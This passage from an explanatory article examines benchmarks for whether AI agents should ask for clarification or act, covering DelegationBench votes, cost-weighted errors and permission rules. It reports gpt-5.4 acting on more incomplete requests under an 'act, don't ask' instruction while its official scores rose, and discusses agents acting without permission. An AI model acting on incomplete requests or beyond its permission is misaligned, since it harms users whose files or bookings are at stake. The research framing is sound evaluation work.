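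### What equal weights hide

The average in the table assumes that both errors are equally bad, which few users would choose to assume. It can also hide large changes in behavior. In one experiment, the researchers added an instruction telling gpt-5.4 to act and not to ask. The model then acted on 97.8% of complete requests instead of 83.4%, but held back on only 65.9% of incomplete ones instead of 78.0%. Its average changed by 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error, while its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points.

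Assume that holding back needlessly has a cost of 1 and acting on an incomplete request has a cost of 20. Over 100 complete and 100 incomplete requests, the model's errors then have a total cost of 457 without the instruction and 684 with it. The one-line instruction raised the total by about 50%, although it left the average almost unchanged.

An agent that always asks would have a cost of only 100 in the same test, because half of the requests are incomplete. If one request in ten were incomplete, which seems more realistic for everyday work, always asking would cost 90 per 100 requests and gpt-5.4 without the instruction would cost 59. A paired test fixes the right answer for each request, but its users still have to supply the costs and estimate how common incomplete requests are in their own work.

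### Where votes and built-in answers disagree

DelegationBench includes 12 scenarios that plainly lack a needed fact. In one, the user wants "the final report" moved, but there are two files with that name. All ten models requested the missing information in all 600 runs. A majority of annotators chose to request it in only 8 of the 12 scenarios. A majority would have acted in three others, and there was no majority in the last one.

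A model that copied those votes would sometimes have to act without knowing what to act on. The annotators may have overlooked the gap or assumed that the agent would work it out. Either way, the built-in answer is the better standard for fact questions, and models lose points on the matching score for following it.

Permission questions are harder to build this way. When Pochampally changed the instruction so that it no longer requested the action, every model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 points. The annotators' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and a majority still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 cases. Judging by their votes, many annotators thought the instruction covered the action even without the request.

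A written rule can settle in advance whether an agent may act. In another part of the study, Pochampally gave three models explicit policies, such as one that allows an agent to reschedule a meeting if all attendees are employees, unless the time slot is protected. Changing one fact changes the right answer, as removing a stock's name does. The models' accuracy was 97% to 100%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. Such tests show that current models can follow a permission rule, but they can't show what an agent should do when the user hasn't written one, which is where people disagree.

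### What a decisive test would need

Some tests already include a penalty for getting help. In *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), an agent can continue, get help or quit. In the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, a correct result scores 1 and a wrong one −1, calling in an expert subtracts 0.05, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the expert always succeeds and the number of steps stays the same, the agent should call the expert whenever its chance of failure exceeds 2.5%, a threshold calculated from these values without any human votes.

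Zhang and colleagues found that, at the same attention cost, the most efficient models gained more than twice as much reward from their questions as the others. Counting questions alone would miss this difference in quality. Dong and colleagues also assigned a cost to each question. The table compares what the tests provide.

| Test | People's choices | Outcome or right answer | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
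| Pochampally | Three votes per scenario | Majority label only | None |
| Testoni and Fernández | One player's choice per turn | Size in the original picture | None |
| *Asking Earns Nothing* | None | Built into the pair | Equal for both errors |
| *Calibration Is Not Control* | None | Task result | Stated for each benchmark |
| Zhang and colleagues | None on whether to ask | Task reward | Measured attention cost |

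A decisive test would need vote shares, outcomes and stated costs for the same cases. The outcomes should come from the people whose files or bookings are at stake, and the costs should be fixed before anyone runs the agents. Since no single value of C will satisfy everyone, the evaluator could report each agent's regret over a range of values. The evaluator should separately report how often each agent acted without permission, for readers who treat permission as a constraint.

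The choice of cases matters as much as their number. If people vote to ask in exactly the cases where asking has the lower expected cost, both scores favour much the same agents and the test can't separate the two scores. The evaluator should look for four kinds of case: high and low ask shares where asking has the lower expected cost, and high and low ask shares where acting does. How often each kind occurs in ordinary work would then show how well votes track expected costs.

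Measuring the matching score also requires larger panels and more runs than DelegationBench used. With three votes and five runs, an agent that perfectly matches a true ask share of 0.4 would have an average matching score of about 0.13 instead of zero, because both rates are so uncertain. With 100 votes and 80 runs, the average would be about 0.005.

All the agents should carry out the tasks with real tools, because their judgments about a proposed action predict their behaviour poorly. One should ask with a probability equal to the share of votes for asking, and another should minimise expected cost using its own estimate of p. If the second often misjudges p, the first may well have the lower cost. The test should therefore include a third agent that sees the same votes but always asks when that share is above a fixed threshold and never asks when it is below. The evaluator would set the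 threshold beforehand on separate cases. If the first agent beats the second but not the third, its advantage comes from the votes, which the third agent can use without choosing at random.
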